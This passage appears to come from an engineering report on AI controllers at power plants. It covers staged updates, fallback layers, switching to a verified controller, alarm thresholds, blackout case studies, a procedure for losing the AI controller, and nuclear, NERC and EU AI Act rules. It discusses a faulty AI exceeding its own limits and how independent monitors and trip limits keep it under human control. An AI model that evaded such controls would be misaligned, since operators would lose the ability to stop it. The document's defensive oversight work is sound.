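If the owner divides the plants between two suppliers, it needs two contracts, two security reviews and two sets of spare parts. Operators who move between plants have to learn both systems. In the earlier example, simulator sessions for 20 operators cost $31,360 a year in wages, and training all of them equally on a second system could double that. Each supplier also has records from fewer plants to learn from. Before paying for a second system, the owner should check that the two products don't run on the same cloud service or use the same underlying model.

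### Staggered updates

Updating plants in stages costs much less. For example, the owner could run a new version at one plant for two weeks, add three more plants for another two weeks, and then update the remaining six. Suppose the update contains a fault that has a 10 percent chance of becoming apparent at each plant each week.

| Stage | Plants with the update | Capacity exposed | Chance of having found the fault by the end |
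|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 1 | 400 MW | 19% |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | 4 | 1,600 MW | 65% |
| From week 5 | 10 | 4,000 MW | Rises with time |

The reserves could cover the loss of all four plants in the second stage. But the fault has a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for the whole month and reaching all ten plants. Staging helps even less with a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. An update that passes its trial in April may fail in the first heatwave of July, when every plant has it. The owner can reduce this risk by running the new version on records from the hottest days, the coldest days and the days with the most problems before installing it anywhere.

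If the update would save an extra $3 an hour at each plant, the delay costs about $15,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of a shared trip. Delaying security fixes is harder to justify, because it would leave six plants with a known weakness for four weeks. It makes sense for suppliers to ship security fixes separately from changes to the model, so that owners can install the fixes within days and wait longer to install the rest.

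The owner cannot stage a change if all the plants share one copy of the software on the supplier's server, because the change reaches them all at once. The owner then needs the supplier to keep the old version running alongside the new one and move plants across in groups.

### Control that survives a lost link

Enercon's turbines had the most valuable defence of the three, an on-site controller that could run without outside input. A gas plant normally has its control loops and protection system on site already, so the owner mainly has to add safe default setpoints. If the link fails, the plant loses the optimiser's savings but keeps generating. At the $30 an hour from the earlier steam example, an outage as long as Enercon's would cost about $39,000 per plant. An idle 500 MW plant loses that much in a little over five hours at ordinary prices.

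The owner should test local control by disconnecting the link at one plant at a time, for longer than a few minutes. A short test may miss software that stops when its licence check fails after a day, or setpoints that become unsuitable when the weather changes. Local control does not protect against a bad model or update already installed at the plant.

A second communication link helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weak points, and it can add new ones. The attackers reached the Polish heat plant through a private mobile network that many wind farms also use as a backup. CERT Polska now recommends blocking devices on such networks from contacting one another, and treating any network the plant's owner doesn't control as no more trustworthy than the internet.

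Havtil recommends planning how to restrict suppliers' access during periods of heightened threat, and rehearsing the response to attacks with security and operating staff. For an AI-controlled plant, the rehearsal should include cutting off the AI supplier. If the operators can't run the plant without the supplier for a week, the owner will be reluctant to cut the connection during an attack.

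## Fallback modes, manual operation and restart

An owner can cut off an AI supplier during an attack only if the plant has a simpler way to run. These fallback modes range from tighter limits on the AI to a shutdown. A plant needs several because nobody knows in advance which of the AI, a sensor, a control loop or the grid will fail.

### Five layers

| Layer | What triggers it | Equipment it needs | Who must be present |
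|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the AI's limits | Its predictions drift, or it keeps hitting its limits | Limits stored outside the AI | A control-room operator, on site or remote |
| Return to conventional control | The AI stops, gives odd outputs or meets unfamiliar conditions | Working control loops and stored default setpoints | A control-room operator, with an engineer on call |
| Run by hand | A control loop or its sensor fails | Manual controls, a second gauge and valves that move | An operator for the failed loop, another for the rest of the plant, field operators and a technician |
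| Shut down | A measurement crosses a trip limit, or the crew can't hold the plant steady | The protection system, battery power and oil pumps | Nobody to start it, but someone to confirm it and look after the machine |
| Restart | The crew has fixed the cause and the grid dispatcher agrees | Power from the grid or a black-start unit, and working phones | A full start-up crew |

A crew goes only as far down the table as it has to, and it can skip rows. For example, an overspeeding turbine has to go straight to shutdown.

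Tightening the limits suits cases where nobody is sure the AI is wrong. In the earlier steam example, lowering the optimiser's ceiling from 518 °C to 516 °C would cost $16 an hour in lost savings. The conventional control system has to enforce the new ceiling, because a faulty AI may fail to stay within its own limits.

When a plant returns to conventional control, the right setpoints depend on the reason for the switch. If the AI has only stopped, the control system can hold the last setpoints. If the crew distrusts the AI, those setpoints are suspect too, and the control system should move gradually to stored defaults.

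Running the plant by hand takes the most people. Keeping two control-room operators and one field operator on duty around the clock takes six people a day on 12-hour shifts, and all of them need recent practice. Switching a loop back to automatic can jolt the plant. While an operator moves the spray valve by hand, the idle controller's integral term may keep accumulating error, so the valve jumps when the controller takes over. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which makes the idle controller follow the operator's setting.

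A shutdown also needs working equipment. For example, once the turbine shaft has slowed down, a small motor has to keep turning it for hours so that the hot metal doesn't bend.

### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture is an established pattern for switching from a complex controller to a simple one. The complex controller runs the process while conditions are well within the safe range. A separate decision module monitors the process and, as Grosvenor and colleagues describe it, switches control to a verified fallback when the system nears the edge of that range. "Verified" means that engineers have shown, by analysis or testing, how the simple controller behaves throughout the safe range.

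The switch has to happen early enough for the fallback to recover. For steam temperature, the switching point is roughly

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\max} - r\tau - o - e$$

$T_{\max}$ is the highest safe temperature, *r* is the fastest rate at which the AI could raise the temperature, and *τ* is the time between checks. The fallback lets the temperature rise by a further *o* before bringing it down, and *e* is the largest expected sensor error. Suppose $T_{\max}$ is 521 °C, the AI could heat the steam by up to 0.5 °C a minute, and the module checks the temperature every minute. If *o* is 1.5 °C and *e* is 0.5 °C, the module must switch to the fallback at 518.5 °C, only half a degree above the optimiser's ceiling.

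An old fallback controller isn't verified just because it has run for twenty years. At Pareh-Sar in 2023, the old fixed-gain spray loop let the steam rise about 6 °C above target after a large increase in load. If *o* were 6 °C, the switching point would fall to 514 °C, below the plant's normal target. An owner with that loop would have to repair or retune it, or lower the steam temperature before large load changes.

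The decision module also can't rely on the AI's own confidence, so Grosvenor and colleagues want an independent check on every consequential action. Their strongest results come from aerodynamic simulation and tracking objects in space, while parts of their reactor control system are still research goals. The reasoning behind the pattern is strong, but they don't show how well it works at a commercial power plant.

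Once the module has switched the AI off, it should stay off until a person turns it back on. Otherwise control could pass back and forth every few minutes, disturbing the plant each time.

### How sensitive to make the trigger

Engineers can put numbers on the trade between missed faults and false alarms. Suppose a monitor compares the measured steam temperature with the AI's prediction every ten minutes. Normally the difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a certain fault shifts its average to 3 °C. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the chances of a false alarm and of a missed fault at each check are

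$$P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \Phi(k), \qquad P_{\text{miss}} = \Phi(k-3)$$

where *k* is the threshold in degrees and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The next table assumes, for illustration, that the plant has four real faults a year and that each false alarm costs two hours of the optimiser's $30-an-hour saving.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Average checks to catch a fault | Yearly cost of false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
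|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | About 1,200 | 1.2 | $72,000 | 1 in 300 |
| 3 °C | 71 | 2 | $4,300 | 1 in 19 |
| 4 °C | 1.7 | 6.3 | $100 | 7 in 10 |

With a 4 °C threshold, the monitor takes about an hour to catch the fault, which may be too slow. A 3 °C threshold cuts that to about 20 minutes and costs little, so it is probably the best of the three for returning to conventional control. But if the same signal tripped the plant, its 71 false alarms a year would cost $7.1 million, at the earlier illustrative cost of $100,000 a trip. An owner should therefore set sensitive triggers for the mild fallbacks and reserve shutdown for clear danger.

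*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. It advises owners to know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. If only one alarm in 19 is real, operators will soon assume that the next one is false. The control system could switch to a fallback mode on its own, but sound an urgent alarm only if a second gauge also shows a problem.

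False alarms also give people a reason to weaken the protection system, as an engineer did with the backup probes at Taum Sauk. Neither an AI controller nor an operator trying to avoid a nuisance trip should be able to change a trip limit. The protection system also needs its own sensors, because the monitor in this example could not detect a high temperature if its only thermometer read low. And it needs a power supply that keeps working after whatever disabled the controls.

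### Callide: a turbine nobody could stop

On 25 May 2021, staff at Callide C, a coal-fired plant in Queensland, Australia, were bringing a new battery charger into service at Unit C4. Power plants run their protection relays and circuit breakers on direct current (DC) backed by batteries, so this equipment still works when the ordinary supply fails. According to Argus Media, the original design did not allow two batteries on the same DC system. During the changeover, the unit briefly depended on the new charger alone, and the charger failed to hold the voltage.

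The unit then lost its ordinary alternating-current supply as well. The turbine tripped, but the generator stayed connected to the grid, which drove it like a motor. The oil pumps had no power, and staff could see little of the machine's condition and had lost the normal means of disconnecting it. The machine spun for about half an hour before it broke apart. Nobody was hurt, but the failure spread across the grid and blacked out large parts of the state, including some of its largest coal ports.

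CS Energy's *Callide Unit C4 recovery* summarises the plant operator's own analysis and a report by Australia's energy market operator. Both found that the generator protection did not operate, most likely because it had lost DC power. An independent investigation led by the engineer Sean Brady also examined the organisation and found that the company lacked effective process safety practices. That finding matters because the charger's failure was only the last step, and reviewers of the switching plan could have asked what would happen if the charger failed while it was the only DC supply.

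Callide involved no AI, but every fallback in the first table would have run into the same problem. Operators can't use manual control if the screens and switches have no power. When power fails, a turbine's steam valves usually close by spring force, but a generator breaker normally needs a powered coil to open it and so stays as it is. An owner should list what each important device does when it loses power. The plant also needs a way to disconnect the generator that doesn't depend on the unit's own battery, such as a substation breaker that the grid company can open on request.

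CS Energy has since improved the protection and DC supplies at Callide C, and the DC supplies at another of its plants. Argus Media reports that the company also changed the design that had ruled out a second battery.

### Ukraine: switching by hand

The attack on three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies on 23 December 2015 had a better outcome. Hackers used stolen passwords to take over operators' computers and open circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried remote commands, so that operators couldn't close the breakers again from the control room.

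Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power to customers within about six hours, but the companies had to work without full remote control for much longer. Like Callide, this case involved no AI.

Manual switching worked in the Ukrainian recovery because the breakers were undamaged, could be operated without a computer, and were within reach of people who knew them. The task was also simple, because a closed breaker stays closed. The recovery is therefore good evidence for keeping hand-operated switchgear and people near it. It is weaker evidence that a crew could run a steam plant by hand for days, because a boiler needs constant adjustment.

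The attack also influenced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The act set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories to study how energy companies could protect their most critical control systems. The options it listed included analogue and non-digital controls, purpose-built control systems and physical controls. It also set up a working group to develop a national engineering strategy for isolating and defending such systems. Companies took part voluntarily, and the act did not require any plant to install an analogue backup.

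An analogue device has no software for a hacker or a bad update to change. Examples include a pressure gauge with a needle and the spring-loaded bolt on some turbine shafts, which flies outward if the shaft spins too fast and strikes a lever that shuts off the steam. Such devices still need calibration and testing, and engineers can install them badly, as with the misplaced probes at Taum Sauk. Duplicating a whole control room in analogue form would be expensive, and few people could still use it. A sensible minimum for an AI-controlled gas plant would be a hard-wired trip button, an overspeed trip that works without the control computers, and separate gauges for steam temperature, boiler water level and bearing oil pressure.

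### Black start and the Iberian blackout

A large steam plant normally can't start without outside electricity, usually from the grid, to run its pumps, fans and controls. If the whole grid has lost power, restoration can begin with a black-start unit, which can start without grid power. This is often a hydro plant, which needs little more than a battery to open its water gates and magnetise its generator. Some gas turbines can also black-start, using a diesel generator.

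The black-start unit first energises a dead power line, then supplies another plant so that it can start too. Operators add customers in small blocks to form an "island", a small grid that runs by itself, and later join the islands together. A small island is hard to keep steady. With the droop control described at the start, adding a load Δ*P* changes the frequency, once it settles, by about

$$\Delta f = -R\,f_0\,\frac{\Delta P}{P_{\text{rated}}}$$

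where *R* is the droop, $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $P_{\text{rated}}$ is the capacity of the units responding. If a single 100 MW unit with a 5 percent droop picks up 10 MW on a 50 Hz island, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz. On a grid with 30,000 MW of responding units, the same load would lower it by less than 0.001 Hz.

The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout, which AI did not cause, began with a rapid rise in voltage that disconnected one generator after another. Restoration began at 12:44 with black starts of hydro plants, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2200 MW power production loss*. By 15:30, Spain had eight black-start islands running, according to Power Peak Digest.

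According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the European expert panel's final report lists failed restorations in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía. Operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones. In Portugal, two black starts succeeded, but Lusa (2025) reports that others failed and that crews had to rebuild some islands. Outside help mattered a good deal, as power came in from France and Morocco, and Portugal was reconnected through Spain at 18:36.

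Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, Spain had restored 99.95 percent of demand, according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). This was fast for a blackout of this size because operators had more than one way to restore power to each area. An owner with a single black-start unit and no connection to a strong neighbouring grid could wait much longer.

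The panel found several reasons for the delays:

- Some black-start units were difficult to start.
- Voice communications failed at distribution companies and generators, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working.
- Solar and other renewable plants that operators couldn't control made the islands unstable.

In the example island, 20 MW of rooftop solar reconnecting automatically would raise the frequency by 0.5 Hz. An AI controller trained on a normal grid would probably have no such swings in its training data, so the crew should leave the controller off until the plant is back on a stable grid.

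The communication failures matter most for plants run from a remote operations centre. If the phones and data links fail along with the grid, nobody at the centre can start the unit or coordinate with the dispatcher. The panel recommends that important generators have voice and data links that can work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network. An unstaffed black-start plant also needs someone who will travel to it as soon as the grid fails, without waiting for a call.

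The panel also wants realistic black-start tests at least every three years. Digital Substation adds that tests should also follow significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. Three years is a long time for a fault to stay hidden. If faults that would prevent a start appear at a rate λ per year and only a test reveals them, the average chance that the unit won't start is roughly

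$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where *T* is the number of years between tests. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, testing every three years leaves about a 15 percent chance of failure, and testing every year leaves about 5 percent. Yearly tests would also suit the crew, whose skills fade faster than the equipment changes.

The blackout is evidence for the value of both automation and human skill. Spain's grid had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, but people had to switch them manually. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and the rest could not be connected in time, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation from the association of European grid operators. The panel recommends automating the switching. The collapse took about 90 seconds, which was too fast for people to stop it, but they were indispensable during the 16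 hours that followed.

### What the agencies advise

The guidance from CISA and its partners supports most of these layers. It recommends that every process using AI be able to return to traditional automation or manual control, and that owners set performance and safety thresholds for switching back. It says the plant's emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. It also says operators should be able to disable AI features, and suggests that owners ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to its supplier.

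The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also suggest adding points for human intervention at safety thresholds, when a second sensor disagrees, or when the plant changes state. A gas plant could then let the AI adjust steam temperature within a narrow band, but require a person's approval before start-up or a large change in load. Operators might make a few decisions per shift this way. A strict reading of the advice would require them to approve every setpoint, which might mean hundreds of decisions and the approval fatigue described earlier.

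The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they will need when the AI fails. They suggest training people to check AI outputs against other evidence, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't set a staffing level, a time limit for takeover or an interval between drills. It covers everything from water treatment to traffic signals, so it could hardly have given useful numbers for a gas turbine, and owners have to set their own. A helpful rule for doing so, from Dai and colleagues, is to expand an AI system's autonomy only when each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action agreed in advance and a named person to call.

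### A worked procedure for losing the AI controller

The procedure below is for a combined-cycle gas plant with two control-room operators and one field operator on shift. All times and limits are illustrative. The crew should keep a printed copy, with phone numbers, beside the controls because the failure may also affect the screens.

**Start this procedure if** the AI goes offline, the monitor switches it off, or any operator distrusts it. Nobody needs permission to start.

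1. **Within 1 minute, turn the AI off.** Press "AI off" and check that every loop shows "conventional". If any loop still accepts AI setpoints, open the hard-wired switch that disconnects the AI server.
2. **Stop changing the plant.** Pause any start-up or change in load. Tell the grid dispatcher if the plant can't follow its output instructions.
3. **Within 3 minutes, check the readings.** Compare steam temperature, boiler water level and bearing oil pressure with their separate gauges. If the two steam temperatures differ by more than 3 °C, trust neither until a third reading settles the question, and reduce load while you wait.
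4. **Within 10 minutes, move to safe settings.** Lower the steam setpoint to 515 °C by no more than 1 °C a minute. Then move the fuel split to the stored value for today's air temperature. Let the plant settle between changes.
5. **Check the valves.** Compare each command with the measured flow. Send the field operator to any valve that doesn't match.
6. **If a loop misbehaves, run it by hand.** One control-room operator handles that loop and nothing else. If a second loop needs manual control, begin a normal shutdown unless a third qualified operator is available.
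7. **Trip the unit at once if** a measurement passes its trip limit and the protection system hasn't acted, or if the crew can no longer tell the boiler's water level. Never disable a trip to keep running.
8. **After any trip, confirm four things:** fuel off, generator breaker open, oil reaching the bearings, and shaft speed falling. If the breaker is still closed, phone the grid company to open the one at the substation.
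9. **Within 15 minutes, call the on-call engineer.** Save the AI's software version, inputs and outputs before anyone restarts its server.
10. **Bring the AI back slowly.** The engineer must explain the failure, and the shift supervisor must agree. Run the AI in advisory mode for one full shift first.

Step 6 allows only one manual loop because the crew has two operators. While one runs the loop, the other has to supervise everything else and talk to the dispatcher. An owner who wants the plant to keep running with two failed loops needs a third qualified person within reach, and should include that person in the staffing plan.

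Step 8 covers the situation at Callide. The grid company should agree to this step in advance, because its operators will hesitate to disconnect a generator after a call from a stranger.

### Testing the procedure in a drill

A single drill can't test the whole procedure, because some faults are too dangerous to create at a working plant. The owner could split the testing into four parts.

| Drill | Where | What the trainer does | Illustrative pass mark |
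|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes offline | At the plant | Disconnects the AI server without warning the crew | All loops on conventional control within 1 minute, with output steady for an hour |
| AI is misled | Simulator | Makes the main steam sensor read 4 °C low after hours of normal running | AI off within 30 minutes, with no trip |
| Long manual run | Simulator | Fails the spray loop and keeps it failed through a shift change | No trip, and the new crew can explain the fault |
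| Control power fails | Talk-through beside the equipment | Declares every screen dead and the breaker stuck closed | Grid company on the phone within 5 minutes |

Before the drill at the plant, the trainer should warn the grid dispatcher and choose a day with plenty of spare power. The trainer should stop the drill if a real alarm sounds. An observer records when the crew notices the problem and when it completes each step. These times replace the guesses in the takeover condition.

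The second drill is the most informative because no alarm signals the fault. If crews find the bad sensor only after the trainer gives a hint, the owner needs a better display or an independent sensor, and shouldn't just repeat the drill until they remember the answer.

By the calculation used earlier for simulator crews, if five crews each pass once, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent. If each crew passes four times in a year, with a different fault each time, the upper limit falls to about 14 percent, or a little more because the same people are tested each time. The owner should keep adding results over several years, but start a new count after a major change to the AI, the controls or the crew.

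Technicians should also test the equipment without the operators. During a planned outage, they can disconnect the battery charger and check that the batteries alone can open the generator breaker and run the emergency oil pump for as long as the shaft takes to stop.

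## Who is responsible: licences, law and supplier contracts

The procedure for loss of the AI controller works only if somebody on shift has the authority to press "AI off". At most power plants, the owner decides who has that authority. US nuclear plants are the main exception, because federal rules specify who may move a reactor's controls. Since March 2026, those rules have also included a test of whether a new plant is safe without any human action.

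### Five criteria for a plant that is safe without people

The NRC wrote its older licensing rules around large water-cooled reactors. Part 53 of its regulations, finalized in March 2026, is an alternative for companies that want to build other kinds. The NRC received 152 submissions on the draft, containing 915 comments (NRC, 2026).

Part 53 puts each plant in one of two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can limit the effects of an accident without human help, and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To qualify as self-reliant, a design must meet all five criteria in eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. In plain words, they are:

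1. The plant stays within the safety limits for accidents without relying on anyone to act.
2. The risk assessment, which covers a wider range of events, reaches acceptable results without human action.
3. The analysis that divides tasks between people and machines leaves people with no task that safety depends on.
4. Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and equipment failures can't credibly force someone to operate the plant by hand.
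5. No human action is important as an extra layer of protection.

The requirement that a plant not be vulnerable to human error is probably the hardest to meet. Three Mile Island's emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators were able to reduce it, so a plant with the same arrangement would not meet the requirement. A designer can meet it with cooling that has no pump to switch off, or with a device that blocks an order to stop cooling while the water is too hot.

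The test as a whole is strict. For example, the safety analysis for NuScale's small reactors, which were licensed under the older rules, relied on two operator actions in rare accidents. Under Part 53, the company would have to show that the plant met the criteria without those actions.

The wording fits AI awkwardly because it protects safety features against human errors, and a bad command from an AI controller is a software error. The NRC would probably examine such errors in other parts of its review, but an applicant would be wise to treat the AI like a careless operator and show that no command it sends can disable a safety feature.

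None of the criteria for self-reliant status requires a plant to keep generating power, so one that tripped every week could qualify. An owner who cites the status to justify a small crew has addressed only safe shutdown.

### Who may touch the controls

At an interaction-dependent plant, the NRC licenses each operator individually, and senior operators supervise the rest. A self-reliant plant uses "generally licensed reactor operators" instead. A general licence covers anyone who holds the job and meets the licence's conditions, without an application. These operators may both move the controls and direct other operators. The company writes its own programme for keeping them in practice.

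Part 53 still limits what anyone else may do at either kind of plant. The table summarises eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*.

| Action | Who or what may do it |
|---|---|
| Move the reactor's controls | A licensed operator, with limited exceptions |
| Operate other equipment that may affect reactor power | Other staff, while a licensed operator monitors the plant |
| Change output automatically to follow demand | Automation, if something can refuse an unsafe request |
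| Load or move fuel in the core | Staff directly supervised by a suitably licensed person with no other duties, unless the plant refuels while running |
| Depart from a licence condition in an emergency | The company, once a senior or generally licensed operator approves |

eCFR's *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines "controls" as only the equipment that directly affects the chain reaction or the power level, such as control rods. An AI controller that adjusted the feedwater would usually be working on equipment outside that definition. But cooler feedwater can raise the power of a water-cooled reactor, so a licensed operator would still have to monitor the plant during the adjustment.

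That requirement doesn't apply during load following, when a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. Instead, a licensed operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits must be able to refuse a demand immediately. The provision doesn't require the refusing system to be separate from the one making the request. If an AI controller both passed on the grid's demands and checked whether they were safe, the same mistake could make it pass on an unsafe demand and fail to refuse it. An owner should give the power of refusal to something the AI can't change.

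An AI cannot approve an emergency departure from the licence, because under the rule only a licensed person may make that decision. The company therefore needs to be able to reach such a person even if the plant can run for weeks without one.

### Part 57 and reactors run from elsewhere

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed further rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. Microreactors range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and their likely customers include remote communities and military bases. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) sets two conditions for a reactor to qualify. First, a severe accident chosen to cover a broad range of others must not expose anyone in an area open to the public to more than 1 rem of radiation, about what an average American receives from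 all sources in a year and a half. Second, the reactor must not contain more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

Under the proposal, a control room may be on or off the site. Remote monitoring means watching plant data from outside the site, and remote operation means commanding the reactor from there. The proposal defines autonomous operation much more strictly than everyday usage does. The NRC would expect an autonomous plant to run and stay safe without human help, outside commands or "active control system input".

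An AI controller is an active control system, so a reactor that needed one to hold its power steady would not be operating autonomously under this definition, even if nobody were monitoring it. The definition better fits a reactor that holds its power steady through physical effects, such as a chain reaction that slows as the fuel gets hotter. However, applicants may write their own definitions if their safety analysis supports them, so anyone comparing two "autonomous" designs should check how each company defines the word.

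Part 57 would also class a plant as an "operator-independent facility" if it needs no operator action to stay within the 1 rem limit, and as "operator-dependent" otherwise. This test is simpler than the five criteria of Part 53, but a plant that passes it might still be vulnerable to its operators' mistakes. The proposal deals with such mistakes separately, by requiring modern human-factors design wherever a credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above the limit. The NRC also asked the public how to decide whether an error is credible, which suggests that it had not settled on a method.

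Operator-independent plants could use generally licensed operators with lighter requirements than at today's reactors:

- The company would run the examinations. The NRC would approve the examination programme in advance but would not approve the training programme.
- Operators would not need a medical examination.
- A full simulator of the plant would be optional.

Even so, each operator must be able to receive plant data, send out staff promptly and shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are. The display must show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, a requirement that dates from the Three Mile Island accident.

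### One operator for several reactors

Under the proposed staffing section, 57.395, the company would submit a staffing plan, supported by human-factors analysis, to show that its operators could maintain the safety functions in every mode of operation. The plan would also have to cover maintenance, firefighting, security and emergency response. The section sets no ratio of operators to reactors, and a general licence would be valid at the "facility or facilities" where the operator works, so one person could hold authority over several sites if the NRC accepted the plan.

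In the earlier illustrative calculation, if one operator oversaw 20 plants and each takeover lasted four hours, more than one plant would need help at the same time for about 25 hours a year. At operator-independent reactors, this overlap should reduce output but not safety. A shared communication failure is a greater concern because the operator would be unable to shut down any of the 20 reactors. Section 57.395 doesn't specify how long a reactor may keep running after it loses contact, so the staffing plan should set a limit, and the reactor should shut itself down when it reaches that limit.

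The proposal is also unclear about later staff cuts. Its explanatory text says that any change to the staffing plan would need a licence amendment, which means asking the NRC first. The rule instead refers to section 57.312, which governs changes to a plant described in its safety report. The final version needs to make clear which requirement applies, because an owner who has run a reactor for three years without incident will be tempted to remove a post.

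An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The NRC had not finished it by 22 October, when it described a different regulation as the first major change to its reactor rules completed under that order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026). The details given here therefore come from the May proposal, and an applicant should check them against the final text. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate 553-page proposal to change other rules.

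### Inspection and keeping the safety case valid

The case for Part 57 is strongest for very small reactors that cool themselves. Staffing rules designed for a 1,000 MW plant could make a 5 MW reactor unaffordable without making anyone safer. The NRC expects to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, if the application is complete and nothing outside the agency's control causes delay. It estimates that the rule would save industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate. That estimate assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, which is very optimistic for an industry that has barely started.

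NRC's *Proposed Part 57* describes targeted inspections in place of inspectors who work at a site full time. Placing an inspector at each of 2,000 microreactors would be impractical, but occasional visits can miss a fault that develops between them. At Taum Sauk, staff saw that the water was too high 11 weeks before the reservoir collapsed. A yearly inspection on a random date would have had about a one-in-five chance of falling within those weeks.

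More frequent checks can partly make up for the absence of staff, and the proposal already does this for fuel. Sites with nobody present that use uranium enriched to higher levels would have to count it at least every six months instead of every twelve. The NRC could do the same for remote controls, with a yearly test in which an inspector cuts the link without warning.

The other concern is that the safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, may stop matching the plant. Part 57 would allow more changes without a licence amendment. Companies would send the NRC brief descriptions of these changes at least every 24 months and an updated safety report every five years. A supplier that updated an AI controller monthly could release 60 versions between two safety reports. Most would be harmless, but by the fifth year the report might describe software the plant no longer used.

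One strong safeguard in the proposal is that an operator-independent plant must not rely on operator action at any time during its operating life. An owner might add an AI controller and ask a remote operator to catch its dangerous mistakes. If the plant needed that operator's response to stay within the 1 rem limit, it would no longer qualify as operator-independent, and the owner would need individually licensed operators. Owners should test every AI update against this requirement, including updates meant only to save money.

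Approval of a shared design can also repeat a mistake at other sites. Once the NRC has settled a question about a design, it would generally not reopen it for later copies without significant new information, which is efficient if the answer was right. To correct a mistake at existing plants, the NRC could order any changes that adequate protection required. For other changes, it would usually have to show that a substantial gain in safety justified the cost.

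The regulation completed in October lets companies use test data from Energy Department and War Department demonstration reactors, but requires them to identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The same requirement would suit AI controllers at any plant, because a good record at one boiler is evidence about another only after someone has listed how the two differ.

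### Gas, coal and hydro plants

The United States has no federal operator licence for fossil-fuel plants. Apart from state licences, the main training rules come from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. These standards generally apply to larger plants connected to the high-voltage network.

NERC's standard PER-006 requires companies to train plant staff who control a generator in real time and take instructions from grid operators. The training must cover how protection systems affect the plant's output. PER-005 covers staff at a central dispatch centre who can develop their own instructions for plant operators. It excludes dispatch staff who only pass instructions on, and operators at the plant. COM-002 requires training in repeating spoken instructions back, so that staff can catch a misheard number before it leads to a wrong setpoint.

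These standards protect the grid reasonably well, but none of them requires a minimum number of hours at the controls, a test of manual operation, or practice with a failed AI controller. NERC requires certification for the people who run the transmission grid, but not for those who run a gas turbine.

It may also be unclear which standard applies to staff at a remote operations centre. PER-006 refers to plant personnel, while PER-005 describes a dispatcher who instructs operators at a plant. Someone who starts turbines directly from another city, with nobody on site to instruct, doesn't quite fit either description. An owner can avoid a dispute over which applies by giving remote operators both kinds of training.

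NERC registers a specific company as a plant's Generator Operator, and that company is responsible for compliance even when a contractor does the work. Companies can divide the duties through a written agreement registered with NERC. An ordinary software licence does not divide them, so a supplier does not take on NERC duties just because its AI controls the plant's output.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system as well as the plant. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

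An AI system that detects a dangerous gas leak and shuts down a turbine clearly performs a safety function. A steam-temperature optimiser is harder to classify, because it is meant to save fuel but a bad setpoint could damage hot metal. The Act's introductory text supports a narrow reading, describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. The Act's definition is broader, because it also covers components whose failure is dangerous.

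| AI system at a power plant | Likely status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Detects danger and trips the unit | High risk |
| Can change alarm or trip limits | Probably high risk, because a failure could remove protection |
| Adjusts steam or combustion within limits that separate equipment enforces | Probably outside, if a failure can't endanger anyone |
| Searches manuals and past fault reports | Usually outside |

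An owner who wants to treat an optimiser as outside the high-risk category therefore needs to show that the conventional control system rejects bad setpoints and that the protection system works independently, which is much the same evidence an engineer would need. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the provider (the company that supplies the AI) must document why the exemption applies. Advisory mode alone is not enough, because a recommendation can still strongly influence safety decisions.

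The narrow reading leaves a gap for failures shared by many plants. If ten plants trip together because of the same optimiser, each may shut down without damage while customers lose power. A blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment, but because that harm is indirect, a supplier could argue that its product was not a safety component.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, so a provider can't just add a stop button and assume that somebody will press it in time.

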